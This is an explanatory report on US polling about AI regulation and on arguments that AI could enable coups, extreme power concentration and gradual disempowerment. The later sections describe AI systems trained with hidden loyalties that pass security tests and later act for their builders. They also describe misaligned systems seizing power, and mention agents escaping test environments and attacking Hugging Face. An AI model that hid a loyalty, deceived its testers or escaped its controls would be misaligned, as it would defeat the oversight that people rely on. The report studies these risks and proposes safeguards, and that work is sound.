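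The same report shows how much a party breakdown depends on the pollster's definitions. In its spring release, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) said that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little. The August report puts that figure at 61% for the same spring wave. It counts people who gave no party as independents and appears to exclude those who lean towards a party, which left 162 independents among 1,330 respondents. The figure for all adults is the same in both reports.

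Most frequent users of AI wanted more regulation, though they were less likely to want it than other people. In the summer wave, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Unfamiliarity with AI therefore explains little of the demand for rules.

None of these questions shows that people want regulation because they fear concentrated power. Someone may want rules against deepfakes or rules that protect children without having a view on how many companies build frontier models. The Little Tech Association's poll did include questions about antitrust law, a remedy aimed at concentrated power. According to Axios, 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies and 67% supported bipartisan efforts to strengthen them, while 4% or fewer opposed each step.

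The low opposition partly reflects a lack of firm opinions. If 68% supported antitrust enforcement and 3% opposed it, the other 29% took neither side. Antitrust law is technical, and more respondents might have opposed enforcement if the question had mentioned arguments against breaking up or restricting American companies. Still, the result shows that many people who object to the companies' power accept a remedy aimed directly at that power, not only safety rules.

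Many Americans are also unsure which level of government should regulate AI. Annenberg found in the spring that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to, while 33% were not sure. In YouGov's poll from the same period, 31% supported the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure. It is consistent to want federal leadership and also want states to keep the power to act, especially if there are no federal rules yet.

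### How low AI ranks among voters' issues

Most voters call AI regulation urgent when a pollster asks about it alone. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters, randomly selected from a national voter file, on 15–18 May. Some 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

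AI ranks low when voters choose their most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June for the magazine The Argument. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, although 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

Jain adds that 25% of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did rank AI as a top issue, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to prioritize AI. Some may have thought the danger was distant or impossible to prevent. Others may not have been very serious about their answer.

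For its *Nationwide Waste in Government Poll* (2026), the centre-left think tank Third Way asked 1,000 registered voters on 18–24 June to pick the most important issue for Congress to make a top priority, and 1% chose AI and new technology. This is lower than Jain's 6% partly because voters could pick only one issue. Another 11% chose corruption in government. Some of them may have been thinking of technology companies' influence, but the poll does not show how many.

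These results mean that a candidate who supports strict AI rules agrees with most voters but wins few votes because of it. Voters are also unlikely to punish a well-funded opponent of regulation, because they rarely consider the issue. AI regulation could still become more important to voters, and the low figures date from early summer 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

Voters may also encounter AI through local disputes over data centres. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer waves. Of the five AI attitudes it tested for change, only support for data centres and opposition to them clearly shifted. Fox News found 67% opposed in June, including 43% strongly opposed. Daron Shaw, a Fox pollster, called data centres one of the most intriguing political stories of 2026. But local opponents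 may object to noise or electricity bills, which have little to do with who controls AI.

### Doubts about the government

Many people who want regulation doubt that it will work. CBS News asked whether American government policy would make sure that AI "is used in appropriate ways". 6% said it certainly would, 26% said it probably would, 47% said it probably would not, and 20% said it certainly would not.

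About two-thirds of adults told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and about two-thirds told CBS News that policy would not ensure AI is used appropriately. No poll here reports both opinions for the same respondents, but if both figures are accurate for the whole adult population, at least 35% of American adults hold both.

Respondents could have doubted the government for different reasons. Some may think that officials lack the knowledge to regulate AI, and they might welcome an expert agency. Others may think that AI companies have too much influence over officials. Still others may think that the current administration does not want to regulate, and they might simply want a different president. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that people who doubted the government were especially likely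 to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Polls show low trust in companies as well as in government. Axios reports that fewer than one in five people in the Little Tech Association's poll trusted Big Tech to manage the development and deployment of AI. Nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included small businesses, state and local officials, Congress and the Trump administration. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen, and that most Americans had little or none.

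YouGov's technology survey asked more broadly how much people trusted various groups to use technology responsibly. It found that 47% trusted technology companies a great deal or somewhat, a higher share than for the US government (37%) or politicians (22%) but lower than for the military (58%) or health care providers (74%). In the same survey, 76% were concerned about government surveillance and 70% about corporate power.

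A few months later, voters in a Fox News poll narrowly named Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future. Both results can be right, because using technology responsibly is different from threatening the country's future. Together they suggest that a proposal to move control of AI from companies to the state would face public distrust of both. They also suggest that the type of public body matters, since people who distrust politicians often trust institutions with a specific professional role.

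### Evidence from other countries

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed surveys from many countries in *What does the public think about AI* and found a similar pattern. People generally support careful management of AI, regulation and international governance, but they often have only low to middling trust in either technology companies or governments to do this well.

The review also finds widespread concern about jobs, though mostly about other people's jobs. Most people in North America and Europe do not expect AI to replace them in the next few years, although people generally think AI is more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it. Americans similarly expect more harm to society than to their own lives.

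In Britain, the National Centre for Social Research published *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as part of its long-running British Social Attitudes series. The researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, argue that AI is not politically neutral and raises fundamental concerns about power, fairness and governance. They examine how political orientation relates to attitudes towards AI and its regulation. In the United States, such studies usually compare two parties.

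The American percentages on company power should not be applied to other countries. The choice between Big Tech and big government comes from an American argument about the size of the state. Also, most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a British or Brazilian respondent who worries about AI companies may be worried about foreign control as well as private control. Polls outside the United States would have to separate those two concerns, which American polls rarely need to do.

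## The argument that a small group could use AI to take control of a state

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a state. This is a stronger claim than a poll respondent's view that AI companies have too much power. The report was written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI replaces the human cooperation that coups used to need. The report treats established democracies as vulnerable too, and names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

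### Why plotters have needed other people

The argument starts from the observation that taking or keeping power has always required many people. People have to carry the weapons, make the arrests and run the ministries, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the other side. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members got in anyway and voted against the declaration within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

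Established dictators have the same difficulty, because they need censors, police officers, analysts and administrators, any of whom might steal, lie or conspire. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off between loyalty and competence. A general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre people, who govern badly and handle crises poorly.

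The next premise is that AI will become able to do the work of these people. Davidson and his co-authors mean systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber offence. Replacing analysts and administrators would mostly require software, but replacing soldiers would also require large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons, which take longer to build than software takes to copy. A government could therefore automate much of its civil service before its army. This premise is a forecast, since no state is close to running its army and police without people.

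The argument also assumes that AI would obey whoever controls it. A soldier may refuse an order out of conscience, fear of prosecution or concern for relatives in the crowd, whereas an AI system acts on the dispositions that its developer trained into it, which thousands of copies can share. If the developer trains the system to obey one leader, there may be nobody in the chain of command who would refuse. But if the developer trains it to refuse illegal orders, and it reliably does so, a coup could become harder than it is now. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on choices that developers and governments have yet to make.

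If all these premises hold, people who control enough AI can take power without anyone else's consent. They only need to replace enough people that the refusal of the rest no longer matters. Gunitsky, who made a related argument in Foreign Affairs with the security expert Bruce Schneier, adds that AI could also help rulers monitor subordinates. A system might flag a change in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have their own interests. Monitoring could make officials afraid to refuse orders well before AI can replace them.

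All of this describes a deliberate seizure of power. People could also lose influence without anyone plotting against them, a process called gradual disempowerment.

### The three risk factors

Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways in which advanced AI would make coups easier.

**AI workforces loyal to one leader.** A head of state or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Because governments have legitimate reasons to automate, this could look like an ordinary efficiency measure. Officials normally owe loyalty to the law and their institution as well as to their superior. Replacing them with such systems would leave the office with the same legal powers but no staff who could resist the superior's orders.

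**Hidden loyalties.** The people who build an AI system could train it to be secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally for its other users and pass their tests, then act for its builders when an opportunity came. The report gives the example of military robots that pass security checks and later carry out a coup. If AI systems come to design their successors, they could also pass on a hidden loyalty. This risk factor matters most for company leaders, who have no army but might supply the systems that an army uses.

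**Exclusive access to the strongest systems.** A few people inside a company or a government could have AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to plan, persuade and break into computer systems until they were strong enough to take over. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, also treats unequal access to AI as a way for power to concentrate.

Exclusive access could give a large advantage if AI begins to automate AI research, because the leading developer's progress might then accelerate faster than its rivals'. 80,000 Hours notes that many people expect the leading projects to be able, within a decade, to run millions of superintelligent systems that think many times faster than humans. Its profile compares this with the present, when no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. A group with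 millions of such systems would not need to start with a large share of the world's people or money.

The risk factors can reinforce one another. For example, a developer with exclusive access to its strongest model might use it to hide a loyalty in the AI systems it sells. A government that automated its offices with those systems would then unknowingly hand its work to AI loyal to someone else.

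### The main routes and their obstacles

*AI-enabled coups* explains how a small group could take over but does not settle how likely that is. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Solving it would remove the danger that AI takes over for itself, but it would also let plotters rely on AI to carry out their plans.

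Controlling the future is a much larger outcome than a coup in one country, so a general who seized a small state would not qualify unless that state went on to dominate the others. It also does not require a coup. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) comes from the team that wrote the *AI 2027* scenarios, two imagined futures of AI development. In one of those futures, the government partly nationalises AI, and a final oversight committee, of which the company's chief executive is only one member, ends up with extreme power. If such a committee had fewer than 25 members, it would meet the definition even if all of them had been lawfully appointed.

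One of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate is for an autocracy to overtake the democracies in AI. Its ruler would already face few domestic checks, so the main obstacle would be other countries. They would have to fall so far behind that their armies, alliances and economies no longer protected them. The ruler would also have to keep power within a very small circle, since a ruling party with hundreds of influential members would not meet the definition.

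China is the obvious candidate because most of the leading developers outside the United States are there. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan warns that AI could strengthen autocrats' hold on power by improving surveillance and censorship. He also thinks China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology. He wants the United States to stay ahead without letting AI concentrate too much power in corporations or the state. That condition matters because an American lead would block the autocratic route but raise the stakes of a seizure of power inside the United States.

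The other main route is for a democratic head of government to ally with a leading AI company. Legislatures, courts, elections, the civil service and the armed forces all obstruct a head of government acting alone, and a company can face opposition from regulators, police and soldiers. An alliance could weaken both sets of obstacles, because the company would supply AI to replace or outmanoeuvre reluctant officials, and the head of government could keep the state from acting against the company.

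The partners would still have to trust each other, and each would have reason to fear betrayal once the other became strong enough. Governments and companies also quarrel over the terms of their cooperation. Stead and Hobbs call one such dispute, between Anthropic and the US Department of War, a warning shot.

Routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. According to nonplus, the government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. This reason would hardly apply if the government were part of the plot, so the 8% appears to exclude the alliance with a head of government.

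A company leader could therefore succeed in two broad ways, by growing too strong for the government to stop or by keeping the government from noticing. Hidden loyalties would help with the second. The *AI 2027* team calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive would effectively become dictator of the world, and describes that takeover as a quiet one. The share of the danger that comes from companies thus depends heavily on whether anyone could detect a hidden loyalty before the government came to rely on the system.

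### How far to trust the 23%

The estimates combine nonplus's gut judgements with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut judgements. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistencies and show which assumptions matter, but it adds no measurements. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, and nonplus says the ranges around the estimates are wide.

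Such a calculation can be sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Suppose a hypothetical route has four steps, each with a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of completing the route is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. At 70% per step it is 24%, and at 50% it is 6%. The result varies about fourfold across this range, and few people could say with confidence which of the three figures was right for a step.

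Readers also have to adjust the 23% for how likely they think the two conditions are. Someone might think superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that researchers have a 62.5% chance of solving alignment if it does. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.625, or 50%, and multiplying that by 23% gives about 11.5%.

| Reader's joint probability for the two conditions | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Share from routes involving a company leader |
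|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 8% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 4% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 2% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The 11.5% is only the part of the risk that this source covers. A small group might also take control using weaker AI, or using AI that was reliable enough for a coup without being fully aligned. If the reader puts the chance of that at 4% whenever the two conditions fail, the total rises by 0.5 × 4%, or 2 percentage points, to 13.5%.

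The alignment condition could greatly reduce the estimate. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who previously headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Solved alignment would rule out such a takeover, so a reader who accepts his figure for that case cannot put the chance of solved alignment much above 50%. The risk from nonplus's routes would then be at most about 11.5%, even if superintelligence were certain. Christiano hopes for better than even odds of avoiding a takeover but still considers the takeover risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

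An attempted coup by people could also lead to a takeover by AI. A comment under the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to control it. So a failure of alignment might not prevent a coup attempt, but it might change who ends up in charge.

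The 23% figure is best treated as one informed person's judgement that the danger is far from negligible, and is not precise enough to rule out 10% or 40%. The ranking of the routes is more useful because it comes with a reason that others can examine. Companies are subject to governments, whereas heads of government control many of the institutions that would have to stop them.

### Who the public and researchers consider dangerous

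Many of the polls on AI and power are about companies, and majorities of respondents express concern. But in nonplus's estimate, routes involving a company leader make up about a third of the total risk (8 ÷ 23), and most of the risk involves a head of government.

The contrast depends partly on what pollsters ask. When YouGov asked about both governments and companies, Americans were about equally worried about each, and voters polled by Fox News only narrowly chose Big Tech over big government as the greater threat.

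The polls and the estimate also concern different events, since a poll respondent may be thinking of what companies already do. Someone can consistently think that companies have too much influence today and that a president or dictator is more likely than a company to end up with total control.

Hadshar has pointed out that researchers also disagree among themselves, so nonplus's estimate is a poor guide to expert opinion as a whole. No poll has asked Americans how likely they think each route in the estimate is.

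Concern about alliances between companies and governments could bring the two views closer, because someone who worries about companies mainly for their political connections is already worried about something close to such an alliance. IPS Journal's *Enough is enough*, an opinion piece on the backlash against extreme wealth, blames a handful of politically connected billionaires and warns that concentrated media ownership becomes more dangerous when oligarchs and governments work together. The piece is about media and money rather than coups, but it describes the same kind of partnership that nonplus ranks among the two most likely routes to a coup.

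If a government took control of the strongest models from companies, it would address the most familiar public complaint. But if nonplus is right, the move could also strengthen the people most likely to misuse the models, unless courts, legislatures and other outsiders gained power over them too.

### Objections and replies

States would use their armies, police forces and intelligence services to resist a takeover. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. Steckler is writing about rogue AI, and doubts that recent incidents of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking companies are a prelude to AI overthrowing governments by force. His argument also applies to a company leader, who would likewise start without an army. It applies less to a head of government, who already commands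 the armed forces and would only need them to keep obeying once the orders became illegal.

Steckler quotes the opposing view from Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Cotra thinks governments and armed forces may come to depend fully on AI systems, which would make it possible to seize power through them. She had a rogue group of AI agents in mind, but a company leader who secretly controlled the same systems would have a similar opportunity. Military resistance protects a state only if the military can trust its own equipment.

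Competition between developers is another obstacle. If several companies and countries have AI of similar strength, any one that tried to take over would face opponents with comparable tools. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible outcome after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which bottlenecks slow AI progress, competitors soon catch up, effects on the real world arrive slowly and existing governments cope.

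The usual reply is that automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. This is uncertain, because research also needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, which AI cannot produce at will. Competition is also a weaker check on a head of government than on a company. Five competing American developers are all subject to the same government, and a president who could compel or recruit one would not have to outcompete the others.

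Slow adoption of AI would also reduce the risk, especially from loyal AI workforces, because a leader cannot rely on a workforce that the state has not yet installed. Organisations often take years to change how they work, and armies have strong reasons to test new weapons carefully, though competition with a foreign power could push them to adopt AI quickly. Slow adoption would help least against exclusive access, since a small group could use its systems to plan, persuade and hack from outside even if few institutions used AI.

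Some scholars doubt that AI helps autocrats as much as people suppose. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the technology has inherent weaknesses, though they accept that many see it as a way to make repression cheaper, faster and more precise. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but also helps activists organise, resist and expose corruption.

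A ruler who automated the state would still depend on the AI and on the people who maintained it. Gunitsky illustrates this point with a fable by the novelist Stanisław Lem, in which a suspicious king kills his ministers and family, then has himself extended throughout his capital until no one is left to betray him. His own dreams then start to conspire against him.

These doubts are well founded for the tools that autocrats have now, but they are weaker evidence about systems that outperform human experts. The 23% estimate is also based on the assumption that AI reliably obeys, which excludes the most serious doubt. A ruler who depended on 20 engineers instead of 200,000 officials would also have far fewer people to watch, pay or frighten.

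### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors want safeguards in place before AI can give meaningful help to a coup. They ask AI developers to:

- write rules against using AI to seize power, and build the models so that they refuse to help, even when the order comes from inside the company;
- let auditors search models for hidden loyalties, and protect the models against tampering by insiders as well as outsiders;
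- share information about what their systems can do and how they use their computing power;
- give several independent groups access to the strongest systems, so that no small circle has them to itself.

They ask governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also advise against merging AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

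The measures closely match the risk factors. A military AI system that refuses illegal orders would restore some of the restraint that reluctant soldiers provide. If the state used several AI suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems could not spread through the whole state. Wider access to the strongest models would give legislatures, courts and rival companies some means of defence.

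Some of the measures are difficult to carry out. Auditors would have to find a loyalty that a model's makers had designed to go undetected in tests. Someone would have to decide which orders are illegal, possibly within minutes and during a constitutional crisis. Sharing a model that is very good at hacking makes a monopoly on that ability less likely, but it also lets more people misuse it. Sharing it only with a parliament's security staff or a trusted auditor would be less risky than publishing it, but someone would have to choose the recipients.

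The hardest case for these safeguards is a leader who removes them while seizing power. Davidson and his co-authors accept that this could happen, but argue that one person cannot remove every safeguard alone, and that some leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. They also argue that leaders have reason to agree to limits now, while nobody knows who would gain power. 80,000 Hours similarly holds that preventing extreme concentration of power is in the interest of almost everyone, including most powerful people.

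That reasoning is more persuasive when applied to companies, which have many rivals and are subject to a government, than to a head of government who already expects to win. The government takes part in the routes that nonplus considers most likely, so safeguards that only the executive enforces would be weakest against those routes. Courts, legislatures and outside auditors would need their own access to the AI systems and the legal power to stop their use.

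## The argument that AI concentrates wealth and weakens ordinary people's influence

A small group could gain power over everyone else without plotting a coup. Companies might replace workers because AI was cheaper, and governments might come to rely on the companies' profits for revenue, until those in power had little need of anyone else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in this way. Central bankers now discuss the economic part of the argument, about who will receive the income from AI, but the political part is more speculative.

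### Why AI may favour large companies

Training a frontier model is expensive, but copying the finished model is cheap, so the training cost per user falls as the number of users grows. A training cost of $1 billion works out to $1 per user if a billion people use the model, and $100 per user if ten million do.

Running each copy still costs money because every answer uses chips and electricity. If F is the training cost, n the number of users and c the cost of serving one user for a year, the average cost per user in that year is F/n + c. The table assumes, for illustration, that c is $20.

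| Users | Training cost per user | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1 | $21 |
| 100 million | $10 | $30 |
| 10 million | $100 | $120 |

If training a model costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $20 a year, a company that charges $30 a year needs 100 million users to break even. If the largest company cuts its price to $25, a rival that matches it needs 200 million. At that price, the largest company, with its billion users, still makes $4 billion after paying for training, while a newcomer with ten million users loses $950 million. The newcomer has to find investors to fund those losses and pay for training again when better models come out.

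High fixed costs do not guarantee a monopoly. If two large developers have equally good models, they can undercut each other until the price falls to about $20 per user in this example. Users would get most of the benefit, but neither developer would recover its $1 billion, and investors might refuse to fund the next model. Open-weight models also hold prices down. A company that runs another developer's published model pays the $20 per user but not the training cost, so a frontier developer can charge much more only while its model is clearly better.

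The cost of serving users depends on chips, data centres and electricity. When these are scarce, a company that has already secured them can expand while its rivals wait, however good their models are. Scarcity can also shift profits from the company that trained the model to whoever makes the chips or owns the data centre. Many developers can therefore compete while other parts of the supply chain are heavily concentrated.

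Control of distribution gives some developers a further advantage. Google owns a cloud business, a search engine and the Android operating system, so it can put its AI in front of people who did not seek it out. A smaller developer has to attract its own users and may have to rent computing power from a competitor.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed some of these advantages at Yale University on 12 November 2026, in his *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*, he said that AI depends on data, computing power and improvements to models, and benefits from economies of scale and scope. Economies of scope arise when one product serves many purposes, such as a model that writes software and also answers customers'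 complaints. Barr thought the leading AI companies' advantage might prove unprecedented.

He was also concerned about the businesses that use AI. ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* reports that he warned large businesses could afford to keep investing in advanced systems, while smaller ones might lose market share and gain less in productivity. Competition among AI developers would not prevent this, because even if a supermarket chain and a corner shop paid the same price for a model, only the chain could afford to rebuild its ordering, pricing and deliveries around it.

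Barr was not predicting this outcome, and Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) also quotes him on the alternative, in which competition makes AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" and small businesses gain skills and information they now lack. In July, Barr's *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) had raised the possibility that lower- and middle-income workers would benefit most.

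### The shift of income from workers to owners

National income goes partly to workers, as pay, and partly to the owners of businesses and other property. Barr said that American workers received 52.8% of national income in the second quarter of 2026, the smallest share on record. Their share had stayed between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War, then began to fall in 2001. If workers still received 60% of the same national income, they would be paid about 14% more.

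AI cannot have started this decline, which began two decades before ChatGPT. ANI reports that Barr attributed it to technological change, market concentration and workers' weaker bargaining power. But the decline sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep over the past year, so AI may have added to it recently. Barr accepted that measurement problems account for some of the fall, but according to Asianet Newsable, he said a clear downward trend remained after adjusting for them.

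Barr's figures conflict with a premise of *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, that labour's share of American output has been remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century. The two use different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. If he is right, the share was already falling for other reasons, and a further fall would be weak evidence that AI was displacing workers. His figures also show that the share can fall a long way without any machine that does everything people do.

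Workers can get richer while their share of national income shrinks. Suppose income grows from $100 to $120 and workers' share falls from 60% to 55%. Their income rises from $60 to $66, while owners' income rises from $40 to $54. If workers' share falls to 50%, they stay at $60 and owners get the whole gain. If it falls below 50%, workers earn less than before. A family's standard of living depends mostly on how much it earns, but its influence depends more on its share of the total, because people compete with one another to buy land, fund campaigns and own newspapers.

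The owners' share goes mainly to a small part of the population. Citing the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, Barr said the wealthiest 1% of American households hold about a third of the country's wealth, nearly $60 trillion, and the bottom half hold 2%. The average household in the top 1% is therefore roughly 800 times as wealthy as the average one in the bottom half. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of American assets and households shared it in proportion to their current wealth, the top 1% would get about $330 billion and the bottom half $20 billion.

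Much of that wealth is already in technology companies. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, writes in The Nation's *AI for the People* that companies there are worth more than $18 trillion, over a quarter of the American stock market, and that five of them are worth more than $1 trillion each. That total includes business other than AI. Share prices also depend on expected profits, so investors could lose a great deal if AI became the cheap commodity that Barr described.

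According to Barr, AI has displaced relatively few workers so far, though there are signs that it is replacing younger and less experienced ones in some sectors. A simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, suggests that the small number may not be very reassuring. In the model, AI takes over all tasks within a fixed period, and wages rise at first but collapse before the last task is automated. Wages can rise partly because machines make the remaining human work more valuable, until too little of it is left to employ everyone.

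The model assumes that AI will eventually do everything, so it shows that a collapse is possible but not that it is likely. The model also makes the theory hard to test, because rising wages would fit both the pessimistic account and an optimistic one.

### Why governments and companies need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy and the state serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Both also depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives those in charge a reason to keep others healthy, educated and fairly content even when nobody is protesting. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence more important than deliberate steering, and easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

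Companies need workers to make their products and customers to buy them, and most customers earn their money by working. If AI did the work, companies could sell to one another and to the owners of capital, and they would have less reason to make things for people who no longer earned much.

Governments need people to pay taxes, run the administration and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need led states to become more inclusive. Governments had to pay for schools to get a skilled workforce, and they had reason to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army. Kulveit and colleagues also credit investment in education and the rule of law with helping autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations.

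AI could reduce the need for people in each of these roles. If AI companies produced most of the country's output, the government could fund itself by taxing their profits and would lose less by neglecting education. Automated police and soldiers would replace people who might refuse orders, a concern that is also central to the argument about AI-enabled coups. If AI also drafted and interpreted laws too complex for people to follow, citizens would need AI to find out what their rights were.

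Some states already depend less on their people. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its money from a source such as oil instead of from taxing its population. People who pay little tax tend to be less involved in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named a similar danger from AI the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that leaves many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals. They worry that governments and companies with AI that can replace workers will stop investing in people, just as some oil states have.

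The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Rich democracies might handle a windfall from AI equally well. But oil replaces only a government's tax revenue, so an oil state still needs officials, police and soldiers. Advanced AI might do their work too.

Oil fields also stay where they are, which makes them easy to tax, while an AI company may be able to move its profits or data centres abroad. A government funded mostly by AI profits could therefore come to depend on a few companies. In oil states, power usually gathers around a ruler, but with AI much of it could go to the companies' owners.

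Gradual disempowerment might even leave no group of people in control. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might make so many decisions, so quickly, that the people nominally in charge could not oversee them. A chief executive who had to approve whatever an AI system recommended, because rivals were doing the same, would also have little power. More people would then lose influence than under the concentration of power that most poll respondents have in mind.

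### How one loss leads to another

Companies, governments and the public normally restrain each other. Governments regulate companies, voters can replace governments, and newspapers expose wrongdoing by both. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the influence these groups have on each other can also spread harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise advertise the benefits of automation and lobby against taxes on it. If this worked, the company would have more money to spend on further advertising and lobbying.

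The economist Kaushik Basu writes in *Why a universal basic income is not enough* that a handful of billionaires increasingly influence social media and news outlets, and that this already gives a few technology tycoons unprecedented political influence. He regards reducing extreme inequality as essential to the survival of democracy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats culture as a separate source of human influence. Ideas, customs and ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so any that destroyed their followers tended to die out. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and passed ideas to each other, a harmful ideology could survive without many human believers. People who got their news and advice from AI might also find it harder to notice that they were losing influence, or to organise against it.

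Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable and may not feel a loss. The economy grows quickly, but AI systems direct a growing share of resources. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but have little influence over the states they live in. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford even food and energy because AI systems outbid them for land, electricity and raw materials.

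Stopping the process would be difficult because each step might benefit whoever took it. A company that kept human managers could lose to one that replaced them, and a country that kept human analysts could fall behind a rival. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions when they hire people, but few equivalent requirements when they use AI. Expectations could speed up the change, because students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. This leaves fewer skilled people to compete with AI.

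This argument rests on incentives and historical examples, and it doesn't measure how far the process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the proportion of widely consumed content that people create. These figures could show that people were doing less, but they would not prove that people had less influence, since a company's owners can delegate many decisions and still fire the manager.

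*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing riots, new laws or a collapse in consumer spending. Local opposition to data centres is an early sign that people may resist AI well before it can do most jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, however, that governments will become better at predicting and suppressing unrest as they automate, so resistance is most likely to work if it comes early.

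### Whether earlier automation is a guide

Machines have replaced human work for more than two centuries, and living standards have risen enormously. In October 2025, Christopher Waller, another Federal Reserve governor, used this record to argue that new technology almost always disrupts people's lives but reliably raises productivity and living standards (Waller, 2025, *Innovation At The Speed Of AI*). In the 1880s, only a few wealthy city dwellers and some industrial users had electricity, but by 1945 it had reached 85% of American homes. Waller wanted to let the disruption from AI happen so that people could get the benefits.

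Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to do more complex work. A calculator does sums, but a person still decides which sums are worth doing, and AI may eventually do both. If it can do nearly every task better and more cheaply than people can, displaced workers will have no obvious other work to move into.

The reply holds only if AI becomes that capable and people do not keep many jobs for other reasons. Customers may prefer a human nurse or teacher, and the law may require a human judge. The historical record is strong evidence about machines that leave some valuable work for people, but much weaker evidence about machines that leave none.

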